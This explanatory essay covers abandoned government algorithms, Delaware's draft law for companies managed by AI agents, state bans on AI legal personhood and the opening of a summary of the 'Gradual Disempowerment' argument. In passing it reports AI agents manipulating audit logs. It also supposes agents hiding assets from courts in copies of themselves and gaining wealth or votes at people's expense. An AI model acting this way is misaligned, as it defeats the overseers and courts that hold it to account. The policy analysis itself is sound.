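Governments have given up many automated systems besides Robodebt. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, which studies data and social justice, found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. Of these, 33 were in North America and 10 in the United Kingdom. More than half (32) were in policing and law, and another 12 were used to detect fraud in welfare and benefits.

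Only 31 of the 61 cases are full reversals, in which public bodies gave up a system they had already put into use. They dropped another three systems during development and nine after a pilot. The remaining 18 cases are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. A ban passed before the police adopt a tool does not show that the city could have given the tool up after adopting it. The researchers caution that some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban.

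Several pressures usually worked together, so the counts overlap. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, civil society criticism or protest in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes for bans, and about ten were lawsuits and formal complaints. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues conclude that challenging a system once it is in place takes a lot of work and resources.

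The survey shows that institutions sometimes take automated decisions back. Los Angeles police used the crime-forecasting tool PredPol from 2009 to 2020 before dropping it, and a Dutch fraud-detection system called SyRI lasted from 2014 until a court struck it down in 2020. But PredPol advised officers who were still on the payroll and still knew how to patrol. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its MiDAS software to accuse claimants of fraud automatically, a narrower change than giving up the software. These cases are weak evidence that an office could take decisions back after letting nine tenths of its caseworkers go.

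Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people should get, and that courts eventually ordered a halt. A court can stop a system in a day, but its order does not determine how quickly a state can put skilled assessors back to work.

The 61 cases cannot yield a rate of reversal because nobody knows how many systems governments were using. The 31 systems that public bodies abandoned after use would be one in ten if governments had used 310 systems, but one in a hundred if they had used 3,100. Few governments kept public registers of automated systems, so the researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents by keyword, mostly in 2020. They were more likely to find scandals this way than systems that were quietly retired. They also counted paused systems, which may come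 back.

Many systems survive because their users want to keep them, so even a complete register with a low rate of cancellation would not show that institutions were unable to leave. The relevant figure for irreversibility is the share of serious attempts to leave that succeeded, with the time and money each attempt took. A survey of cancelled systems necessarily omits failed attempts, so it would miss the Post Office's abandoned moves to IBM and to New Branch IT, which are some of the best evidence on how an institution gets stuck.

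Nearly all the reasons for cancellation begin with somebody noticing that a system is wrong or unfair. If a system makes few mistakes while the office's caseworkers lose their skills, reporters would have little to investigate and claimants little reason to sue, so the pressures that ended Robodebt might never arise.

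## Delaware's proposal for companies run by an AI agent

Delaware is considering a type of company whose manager would have to be an AI agent, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. The company would have legal personhood, so it could hold legal rights and duties. Its contracts would be institutional decisions that no person would need to make or even read. By contrast, people still managed the institutions that used Robodebt and Horizon, even if they didn't understand what the software was doing. Delaware is a good place to see whether legal recognition makes dependence on AI harder to undo, because the draft law that creates the status also sets a date for ending it.

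Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

### One owner and a software manager

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Each AIC has a single owner, called its member, who supplies the capital and names an AI agent as manager. The AIC can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. It may have any lawful purpose except banking.

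The company has legal personhood, not the agent, and the member keeps more power than some descriptions suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. The member can also change the agent's training and abilities, and can dissolve the company at any time.

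Owning an AIC does not by itself make the member liable for the company's debts. To keep that protection, the member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". If the state set the minimum capital at $200,000, an AIC that owed $300,000 would need total assets of more than $500,000, including at least $200,000 in cash or something close to it. If the capital falls short, the member must top it up, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. The member also loses protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or by letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

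An ordinary parent company already has limited liability, but a court can sometimes set that aside if the parent used its subsidiary as a mere instrument. The draft's main extra benefit for owners is that it rules out this argument, and similar ones from the law of agency, as long as the AIC had enough capital at the time. In exchange, owners must commit capital, which Delaware doesn't generally require for a limited liability company (LLC).

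The agent must document each of its actions in a signed record, and the member must keep the records for at least two years after leaving the trial. State officials can inspect them, but records submitted to the state are exempt from public-records requests. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the proposal by the law firm Fasken, cites recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated audit logs and raises the question of how officials could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence about its own conduct.

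AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state may waive some of its rules. Only organisations could own AICs or be their customers. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. A shop like that could not test its business in the sandbox because it sells to individuals.

A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would choose the participants. The secretary of state, who oversees company registration, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it was breaking the law or acting against the interests of the state or its residents. The participant could appeal to the committee but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court. The Court of Chancery,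 Delaware's business court, could also dissolve an AIC for cause if a creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general asked it to.

### When it was announced and when it would end

Reports give different announcement dates because the draft bill and a related partnership were announced separately. A subcommittee of Delaware's AI Commission proposed the bill in June 2026, as Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported on 30 June. On 14 July, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, presented the idea in Fortune and announced a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai. Fasken uses the June date, while WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* uses the July one.

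The draft sets separate time limits for the sandbox, each test and the law itself. Officials must start the sandbox within six months of enactment, and it lasts 30 months from the day it starts. A participant must finish its test within 24 months of receiving a registration number. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the state legislature extends it. If officials take the full six months to start the sandbox, it will end on the same day as the law.

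Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, said in late October that the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). Lawmakers could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the bill levies a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would need to vote for it.

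### A target for lawsuits or a shield for owners

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that software will do business on its own whether or not the law recognises it. In their view, a legal identity gives injured people someone to sue and money to claim, whereas refusing one would push the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks. In *Agents, Inc*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach argues that existing tort, contract and agency law alone cannot ensure that somebody is answerable for what an AI agent does. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" given its position in company law.

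Critics doubt that the problem calls for a new kind of company. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that owners would outsource their liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the damage that AI-run companies might do. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an overly generous liability shield that nobody has properly justified, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, thinks the shield will encourage companies to use riskier models.

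The two sides are partly arguing about the amount of capital. An AIC with $50 million and a modest line of business would be easier to recover damages from than many small companies today. One with $200,000 could cause losses of many times that amount, and whoever it harmed would bear most of them. The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum capital and does not require insurance, which may be hard to get anyway. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that by mid-2026 American insurers had 2,369 filings in force that excluded generative AI from coverage.

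On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to hand over documents about the plan dating back to January 2025 by 9 November. Comer feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts and let hidden interests write rules that shut out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*. Meyer pointed out that a congressional election was five days away and said he would wait for the "political winds" to die down. The Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer should lose the chair in January, and his successor may or may not pursue the matter.

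### Argentina's bill makes a person answerable

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that could exist without shareholders. AI agents or robots would run it, sign its contracts and hold its assets. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill requires a human to answer for the company's debts.

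Delaware would require an owner but shield it from most of the company's debts. Under Argentina's approach, there would be no owner, but a person could lose their savings over the AI agent's contracts and so would have a strong motive to stop a company that was going wrong. A Delaware owner that had followed the rules would have a weaker motive, because it would mainly risk the capital it had put in. Neither arrangement ensures that anyone knows how to run the business once the agent stops.

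In a note on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's criticism of Argentina's bill, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins imagines an AI model that has replaced a company's chief executive by 2076 and donates to political campaigns. Political donations would matter a great deal for reversibility, because a company could use them to defend the law that created it. Delaware's draft does not mention donations. It gives an AIC the power to do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated business, and courts would decide the limits of that power.

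### Does recognition make dependence harder to undo?

Lenders and customers could make the status hard to withdraw because they would rely on it. A bank that lends to an AIC, or a hospital that buys services from one, expects the company to keep existing. If Delaware had a dozen AICs, the state could deal with each creditor individually, but if it had 50,000, the creditors would form a lobby to keep the status. Companies close every day, though, and under the draft an AIC would close in the usual way, by collecting its assets, paying its debts and giving the remainder to its owner.

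An AIC must also tell each business partner, before any dealings, that its test is temporary and when it should end. The legislature keeps the power to amend or repeal the AIC chapter, and any change applies to every existing AIC. American states have commonly reserved such a power since *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the Supreme Court treated a corporate charter as a contract that a state could not simply rewrite. A lender who has had these warnings can hardly claim to be surprised when the test ends. But if Delaware later made AICs permanent, lenders would no longer be warned of an end date and would have much better reason to feel cheated by a repeal.

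Owners who gain a liability shield would also have an interest in keeping the law, much as pensioners defend Social Security, and so would their suppliers. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media, but the company might earn far more if every AIC needed its kind of software.

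The state government would also profit. Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to the state's finances, as Spotlight Delaware reported. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs to raise $20 million, about 1% of what it now collects from companies. A trial with a few dozen participants would hardly affect the budget, but a permanent and popular version might.

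Firms that save money by letting AI manage them will defend the practice whether or not they have a special legal status. Legal recognition gives them a further, narrower interest in keeping the liability shield. Legislators could reduce the shield, for example by raising the capital requirement, without taking any decisions back from AI agents. They could also abolish the AIC, and the same agents might then run ordinary companies. Lobbying over the status may accompany dependence on the software, but either could exist without the other.

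Competition between jurisdictions is a more serious obstacle. Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away from Delaware. If one of them copied the AIC and Delaware then abolished its own version, owners could register their companies elsewhere. The argument for adopting the AIC before rivals do would then become a reason not to abolish it first. Delaware might be able to end the status for companies registered there, but not for AI-run companies in general. Congress could act for the whole country, and Burns has warned that a federal takeover of company law could destroy Delaware's business of registering companies.

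Such a race requires demand, and nobody has shown that many businesses want an AIC. Critics summarised by Fasken question whether industry has any interest in a company run only by AI. If few owners wanted one, a state that abolished the status would lose almost nothing to its neighbours. Several states already recognise companies governed through blockchain software, while others have barred AI personhood.

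Court rulings might gradually make the status harder to remove. The draft presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts. Like Australia's deeming provisions, these presumptions give a computer's output legal meaning without any finding about a person's state of mind. Judges would have to decide what a model trained on millions of documents "can derive". Lawyers would write contracts based on their rulings, and other courts might apply them in cases about ordinary companies that use AI.

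This mechanism seems the weakest in the short run. A legislature can overrule a court's reading of a statute, and rulings on an expired law lose much of their practical importance. The trial would also produce few rulings, since tests last at most two years and participants cannot challenge the committee's decisions in court. Judges will have to decide disputes about AI agents with or without AICs.

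The last mechanism limits who could take over from the agent. If an AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days. If the company still has no agent after that, the Court of Chancery may dissolve it. People can therefore run an AIC only temporarily. An owner who wanted permanent human managers would have to move the business into another type of company. The draft has no procedure for this, although other Delaware law might allow it.

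Applicants must swear that they are technically able to shut down the agent, but they need not show that anyone could do its work. The member would have the legal power to take decisions back and access to the company's records, but it might have no staff, skills or working substitute. For example, a holding company with two employees could lawfully own an AIC that handles 30,000 invoices a month. It could turn the agent off in a minute, but the invoices would still need to be processed.

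Such a gap can also develop in an ordinary company. The Post Office came to depend on Horizon although the software never had any legal status. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, but they may approve whatever an agent recommends and employ nobody who could do the work without it. Those directors might at least notice that nobody remembers how to run the business. The law would not require an AIC to have even nominal human managers, so its owner could leave those positions empty from the first day.

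### What existing company law may already allow

The argument that recognition causes dependence is weaker still if AI agents can already manage companies under present law. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to arrange this more than a decade ago. A person forms an LLC with an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions. She then resigns as its only member, leaving a company with no owner that takes its instructions from software. Daniel Gervais and Nay built on this idea in *Science* in 2023, arguing that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without people.

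Patibanda-Sanchez seemed more doubtful when she spoke to the AI Commission. Government Technology reported her view that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because the state's rules contain "human touches". The two positions are compatible, since a person could set up the company and then hand it over. But Bayern's method is still largely untested in court, and a judge might well refuse to treat an ownerless LLC as valid.

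If the method works, an AIC would be easier to undo than an LLC without members. The AIC must have an owner with capital at risk, and the state would know where to find it and could order it to close. An LLC without members might have none of these features, and officials might not know it existed. In that case, a state that refused to recognise AI-run companies would not prevent them and would only make them harder to count. If the method fails, the AIC would give AI agents a role they could not otherwise have, and the case for caution would be stronger.

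### After the expiry date

Delaware's trial would need a three-fifths vote in both houses to start, but the draft has a sunset clause, so the law would end without a vote. Levinson and Sachs suggest comparing how hard an arrangement is to end with how hard it is to start, and by that comparison the trial would be the opposite of entrenched.

However, legislatures do renew such laws. In 2001, Congress set several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire in December 2005. It later made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended the others until they lapsed in 2020. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC law out of the sandbox and into the state's permanent law if the tests go well. Legislators could replace the 36-month limit, and it would then no longer protect the state's choice.

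A hypothetical example shows what would happen if the law expired. Suppose the governor signs the bill on 1 July 2027 and officials take the full six months to open the sandbox. A Delaware company forms an AIC to handle billing for 40 medical clinics, and the AIC receives its registration number on 1 July 2028.

| Date | What happens under the draft |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The sandbox opens |
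| 1 July 2028 | The billing company's 24-month test begins |
| 1 June 2030 | Last day for its owner to notify officials that it will wind down |
| 1 July 2030 | The test, the sandbox and the Act all end |
| 30 August 2030 | Last day to stop offering the service |
| 1 January 2031 | Deadline for the committee's final report |
| 1 July 2032 | The owner may delete the records |
| 1 September 2033 | Late claims expire, if the company published notice of its closure on 1 September 2030 |

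On 1 July 2030 the company has assets of $900,000 and debts of $300,000, and 25 of its clinics have contracts that run into 2031. The owner had to explain in its application how it would meet obligations that outlasted the test. The owner must now perform those contracts or find somebody else to do so, so the clinics should not suddenly lose their billing service.

The owner's easiest solution would be to transfer the contracts to an ordinary company that uses the same AI agent. The clinics would be satisfied, and the AIC would have closed as the law intended. But the agent would still make the same decisions, and no person would have learned to make them. An official who counted closed AICs would record a successful reversal, although only the AIC's legal status had ended.

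The assets are simpler to deal with in principle. The company pays its $300,000 of debts and distributes the remaining $600,000 to the owner. If a clinic then discovers that a billing error cost it $1 million, it can recover at most $600,000 from the owner, unless the owner did something that removed its protection from further liability. The clinic may also struggle to prove the claim, because the owner may delete the agent's records in July 2032, more than a year before the deadline to sue.

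A further problem with the draft's timetable is that the rules on winding up and late claims expire with the Act on 1 July 2030, and no clause keeps them in force for companies that are still closing. A court would probably find a way to pay the creditors under general legal principles, but lenders could not be sure how. The owner could reduce the risk by dissolving the company in 2029, though the three-year period for late claims would still outlast the Act. A short clause preserving these rules until every AIC had closed would solve most of the problem.

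Without that clause, clinics and lenders would have a good reason to ask for an extension in early 2030, even if they thought AICs were a bad idea. Lawmakers might also have to decide on an extension before seeing the results. The committee may publish interim reports but does not have to, and its final report would be due six months after the law expired, when the duty to write it would arguably have expired too. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that the end date will leave legislators with "a full record", but that would require the report to come before the vote.

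### Evidence the sandbox could provide

The 30-day rule could serve as a restoration test. Whenever an agent fails or its owner removes it, the owner has to run the company. The committee could require every participant to do this for two weeks during its test and publish how much of the normal work people completed, at what cost and with how many errors. If most owners suspended business until the agent returned, this would show that they could stop the agent but not do its work.

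The contracts would also provide evidence of dependence, which would be growing if an increasing share of the AICs' business ran past the end of their tests, or if fewer customers had another supplier ready. After each closure, the committee should record how long it took, how much creditors lost, and whether the work went to people, to an ordinary company run by the same agent, or to nobody.

Requests to extend the law would suggest entrenchment only if legislators wanted to end the programme but renewed it because stranded contracts or lost fees made ending it too expensive. Legislators might instead renew it simply because AICs had served their customers well. Committee hearings and letters from creditors would help to distinguish the two reasons.

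To find out whether legal recognition caused the dependence, Delaware would also need to compare AICs with ordinary companies that use similar agents for similar work. If people could resume the work within two weeks at 4 of 20 AICs and 5 of 20 ordinary companies, dependence would be common, but legal status would seem to have little to do with it. If they could do so at 4 of 20 AICs and 15 of 20 ordinary companies, legal status would be a plausible cause. Applicants that the committee rejected would make a better comparison group, however, because owners who choose an AIC may be those who never wanted to employ people.

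The trial's safeguards limit what Delaware could learn from a good result. Customers who know the end date will probably keep another supplier in reserve, and banks will be slow to lend for longer than two years. Easy closures during the trial would therefore reveal little about permanent AICs, whose customers would have no reason to prepare for an end. But if AICs proved hard to close even with these safeguards, Delaware would have strong grounds for not making them permanent.

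## State laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

Four American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed. Delaware, by contrast, is considering a company that an AI agent would run. Supporters of the bans want to stop AI systems from gaining rights that people might later be unable to take back. Critics say legislators may find a ban just as hard to reverse as those rights.

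### Two bans and two definitions

Under Idaho law, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A second sentence protects the status of towns, corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognised as persons before 1 July 2022 (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). The first draft lacked this protection and referred to "animals" rather than "nonhuman animals". The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned within a week with a new version, apparently because the first threatened the status of companies and of human beings, who are also animals (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). The new version passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022).

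Utah's 2024 law has a longer list, which includes land, plants and the weather. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on the list. Governmental entities include courts, local governments, many agencies and the legislature. Unlike Idaho's law, Utah's defines legal personhood. The term means the legal rights and obligations of a human being or any other kind of person, such as a company.

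North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in their statutes. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the term "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". An earlier version of the bill would have denied personhood "or any right personhood entails" to all of these. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

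AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes such laws, counts all four as bans. Liebman disagrees about North Dakota, because the final text only defines a word in the state's code. Tennessee's law seems to work the same way. A definition is weaker than a ban because a later statute could give a right to "a person or an AI system" without contradicting it, and a judge might still recognise an AI system under the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case.

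Later bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go further, declaring AI systems to be "non-sentient entities" that cannot, among other things, own property, hold corporate office, marry or bear responsibility for a harm. Oklahoma legislators have also considered a ban on AI personhood. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022.

### Why the bans mainly affect judges

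Utah's instruction to its legislature has little force, because a future majority could repeal the statute by an ordinary vote and make AI systems legal persons. Judges, towns and agencies cannot repeal a state statute. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect of these laws is therefore to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

There is little sign that judges want to recognise AI systems as legal persons. Liebman found no court anywhere that had done so, and a federal appeals court held in 2025 that an AI system cannot be an author under American copyright law. Judges in New York, Oregon and Connecticut have told people seeking personhood for animals to ask the legislature instead.

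Liebman thinks this deference is a mistake because the legislators in Idaho and Utah deliberated so badly. Nichols told a committee that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found no evidence that anyone had proposed this, and the company would have had strong reasons not to. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in part that it breached the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without ruling on its merits.

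### Companies that software runs

None of the four laws takes personhood away from companies and, according to AI Frontiers, they do not settle whether a non-person may run a company. North Dakota counts an "organization" as a person, and the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, covers foreign and domestic companies and "any legal or commercial entity". If Delaware created its new type of company, North Dakota would probably treat one as a person, since the company, not the agent, would hold the status. The outcome in Idaho is harder to predict. Its law protects entities that the state recognised before July 2022, and an opponent could argue that a company with a mandatory AI manager is something new. The legal writer Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, believes that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies operated by AI, and wants the state to repeal the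 ban.

These laws might keep an AI system from holding a job title. If a state's company law reserves the post of manager for a "person", software cannot be the manager there. But a human manager could still approve whatever the software recommended, as the directors of a Delaware corporation can now. The bills that bar AI from corporate office would also allow this.

A ban on legal personhood for AI systems does little to limit dependence on them, because public bodies could keep using AI systems as they do now. A benefits office in Utah, for example, could let an AI system decide every claim without giving it any rights, as long as the office issued the rulings in an official's name.

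### What the sponsors want to prevent

The early laws had little to do with AI. In Idaho, Nichols said the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for livestock. She admitted that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in the state and called her bill "proactive". The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, defended the first draft as protecting property rights, including the right to own and control technology. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained mostly about environmentalists and animal advocates.

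By 2026, sponsors were worried about AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) describes attempts to run chatbots for public office, companies that appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Michele Reneau, who sponsored the bill in the House, wanted to reserve inalienable rights for humans. Her Senate colleague Mark Pody wanted to draw a line between machines and "God-created life". Legal personhood has no obvious connection to the suicides, since a company can build a harmful chatbot whether or not the chatbot has rights.

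Other supporters want to keep humans liable for what their machines do. Chesterman (2026) explains this concern in *From Slaves to Synths*. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the people it injured, and a car with no assets could not pay. Chesterman would rather require developers to make their code traceable, oversee their systems and set money aside for accidents. He concludes that most states could give AI systems personhood but that none should do so at present. However, his argument supports only withholding personhood, which a state can do without passing a law.

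Another fear is that a company could create as many rights-holders as it could afford to run, because anyone who controls an AI system can copy it. If each AI system had a vote, a company with 100,000 copies could choose the mayor of a city with 60,000 human voters.

Copying is most dangerous for rights that the law grants per person, such as votes. It does not multiply property in the same way, because a thousand copies with $100 each own no more than one system with $100,000. AI systems could still earn a great deal of property, and AI Frontiers accepts that they might use contracts and companies to gain wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. It adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do this without legal status, so it would prefer narrow bans, for example on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts.

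### Property as a reason to obey the law

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarises, argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful because the law could then hold them to account. An AI agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them. If it can own those things, a court can take them away, which gives the agent a reason to follow the law. The agent need not be conscious for this to work, since companies respond to fines without being conscious.

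In a hypothetical case, an agent could gain $300,000 by breaking a contract, but has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. If it owns $2 million, it does better by keeping the contract, because the expected fine of $500,000 exceeds the gain. The fine would not deter an agent that owns nothing, because it could not pay.

The argument works only if the agent cares about losing the money and the court can find it. An agent that expected to lose a case could transfer its $2 million to a copy of itself, leaving the injured party to sue an agent with no money. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because fines influence companies through people who fear for their jobs, investments or liberty. AI Frontiers concedes this last point and says that nobody yet knows how personhood would affect the way AI systems behave. Where a person or company controls the agent,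 a court can already create the incentive by fining them.

Salib and Goldstein's case is stronger when there is no person to sue for the harm an AI system causes. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, the victim has nobody to sue. They compare the agent with a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when it cannot reach the owners. A court might similarly seize an agent's money or order that its software be shut down.

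Utah's ban on AI legal personhood covers obligations as well as rights, so a judge there probably could not treat the agent itself as a defendant, though she might still be able to seize its servers as ordinary property. The ban would therefore make a case like this harder, but perhaps only slightly. Even AI Frontiers says that today's language models probably do not warrant legal personhood and that existing law can deal with the harm they cause.

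### Is a ban as hard to undo as a grant?

AI Frontiers warns that bans on AI legal personhood "could lock in decisions we later regret", because laws can be difficult to undo. Laws that grant AI systems rights can be difficult to undo too, so which kind is harder to reverse depends on what repeal would involve in each case.

Repealing a ban on AI legal personhood would return a state to its earlier position, in which AI systems had no rights either. Nobody would lose a contract, a bank account or a vote. Legislators would have to act again before any AI system became a legal person, and they could do so as cautiously as they liked.

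Repealing a grant of legal personhood is more complicated than repealing a ban. If an agent owns $2 million, owes $500,000 and has promised to manage a hospital's supplies for five years, legislators must decide who gets the remaining $1.5 million and who manages the supplies. The hospital and the creditors could sue to protect what the agent owed them, and the agent could spend its $1.5 million on lawyers and lobbyists to defend its status. Bans do not create such defenders, although they have political support. Liebman reports that the votes in Idaho and Utah split largely along party lines, but the Tennessee House passed its law by 93 votes to 2. A ban is not entrenched if it lasts because most legislators still agree with it.

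A mistaken ban could also survive because its victims had no power to oppose it. Some researchers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think that AI systems might be conscious or become so. Conscious AI systems would be the main victims of a ban, and they would be unable to vote, sue or own money to campaign against it. Levinson and Sachs describe weakening opponents as a way to entrench a law, and here the opponents would be powerless from the start. Some humans might campaign for repeal, but the best-funded campaigners could be companies that wanted to shed their own liability.

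Bills that declare AI systems non-sentient raise the problem of irreversibility most sharply, because they settle a scientifically disputed question by vote. A legislature could repeal such a declaration as easily as any other statute, but repeal would not undo any suffering AI systems had experienced in the meantime.

AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument when it proposes small trials. A state that bans granting AI systems any right or duty can't test even a narrow one, which lowers the option value of waiting because the state learns less in the meantime. The loss is limited for now because other states can still run trials, and Idaho or Utah could copy whatever worked. A national ban would remove that source of evidence.

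### Separate rights, separate answers

Both sides often speak of personhood as something an AI system either has or lacks. On an old and still dominant view, anything with at least one legal right or duty is a person. The legal scholar Visa Kurki, whose theory Liebman explains, instead describes personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and powers, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. In Utah, for example, a four-year-old is a person but cannot be liable for negligence, and a dog can benefit from a trust without being a person. Leibo and colleagues also treat personhood as a bundle and suggest that societies could create different bundles for different AI systems. One example is "sanctionability without suffrage", under which a court could punish a system that had no vote.

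State bans on legal personhood for AI are hard to interpret. Utah forbids it without specifying whether that excludes every right and duty or only a large enough collection of them. Liebman asks, for example, whether a town could tax an AI system if it gave the system no rights.

It also means that the comparison between a ban and a grant can come out differently for each part of the bundle.

| Part of the bundle | Likely defenders of a ban | Likely defenders of a grant | Harder to undo |
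|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Injured people and their lawyers | Developers and owners, if it replaced their own liability | A grant that replaces human liability |
| Property and contracts | Human competitors | Creditors, customers and the AI systems themselves | A grant |
| Voting | Most human voters | AI voters and whoever controls them | A grant, by far |
| Corporate office | Human managers | Firms that have let their managers go | Little difference |

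A law making AI systems liable for harm would be harder to repeal if the system's duty to pay replaced its owner's, because every developer would gain protection from liability worth lobbying to keep. If the system's duty were added to the owner's instead, injured people would have one more source of money and owners would have little to lobby for. A legislature could therefore try adding liability in this way without much risk of being unable to end it.

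Property is harder to take back, but a trust may provide some of the benefit without a full grant. Utah lets people set up trusts for their pets, in which a human trustee legally owns the money and must spend it on the animal. A trustee could also hold money to pay for harm an AI agent causes. Courts could seize the money, and a human would already control it if legislators ended the arrangement. But the agent would have less reason to obey the law than if it owned the money, unless it could use whatever was left.

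If AI systems could vote, people who wanted to repeal that right might have to win an election in which the AI systems took part. In the city with 100,000 copies, the 60,000 humans would lose even if they all agreed. AI Frontiers suggests that voting might teach AI systems civic norms, but this speculative benefit seems far too small to justify granting a right that AI systems could make permanent. A ban on AI voting would take nothing from anyone today, and human voters could lift it whenever they chose.

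Whether a firm still employs people who can run the business matters more than who holds the title in corporate office. A law against AI managers might force a firm without such people to appoint a human, but that person would have to rely on the same software.

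## The gradual disempowerment paper and the claim that control could be lost for good

Delaware's draft and the state bans concern the legal status of AI systems. Some researchers fear a much larger change: people permanently losing their influence over governments, markets and culture, whether or not AI systems have any rights. The best-known argument for this view is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small acts of delegation, without AI seizing power.

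### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps. The first is that governments, markets and other large systems serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. In the second, Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these systems serve people. People deliberately steer institutions, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thought, which gives people leverage they rarely notice. A government needs wages to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to fight, so it has reason to keep its people healthy and fairly content even if its ministers don't care about them.

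The third step is that AI removes the need for people's cooperation. Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to refuse two thirds of all claims. In the office's first year with AI, she needs 400 caseworkers to go along with her, some of whom would leak or ignore the instruction. In the fifth year, she needs only one supplier to change a setting. The caseworkers never had a formal right to block her, so Parliament has taken no power from them, but an informal check on her has gone. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil or other natural wealth and so depend less on their taxpayers' consent.

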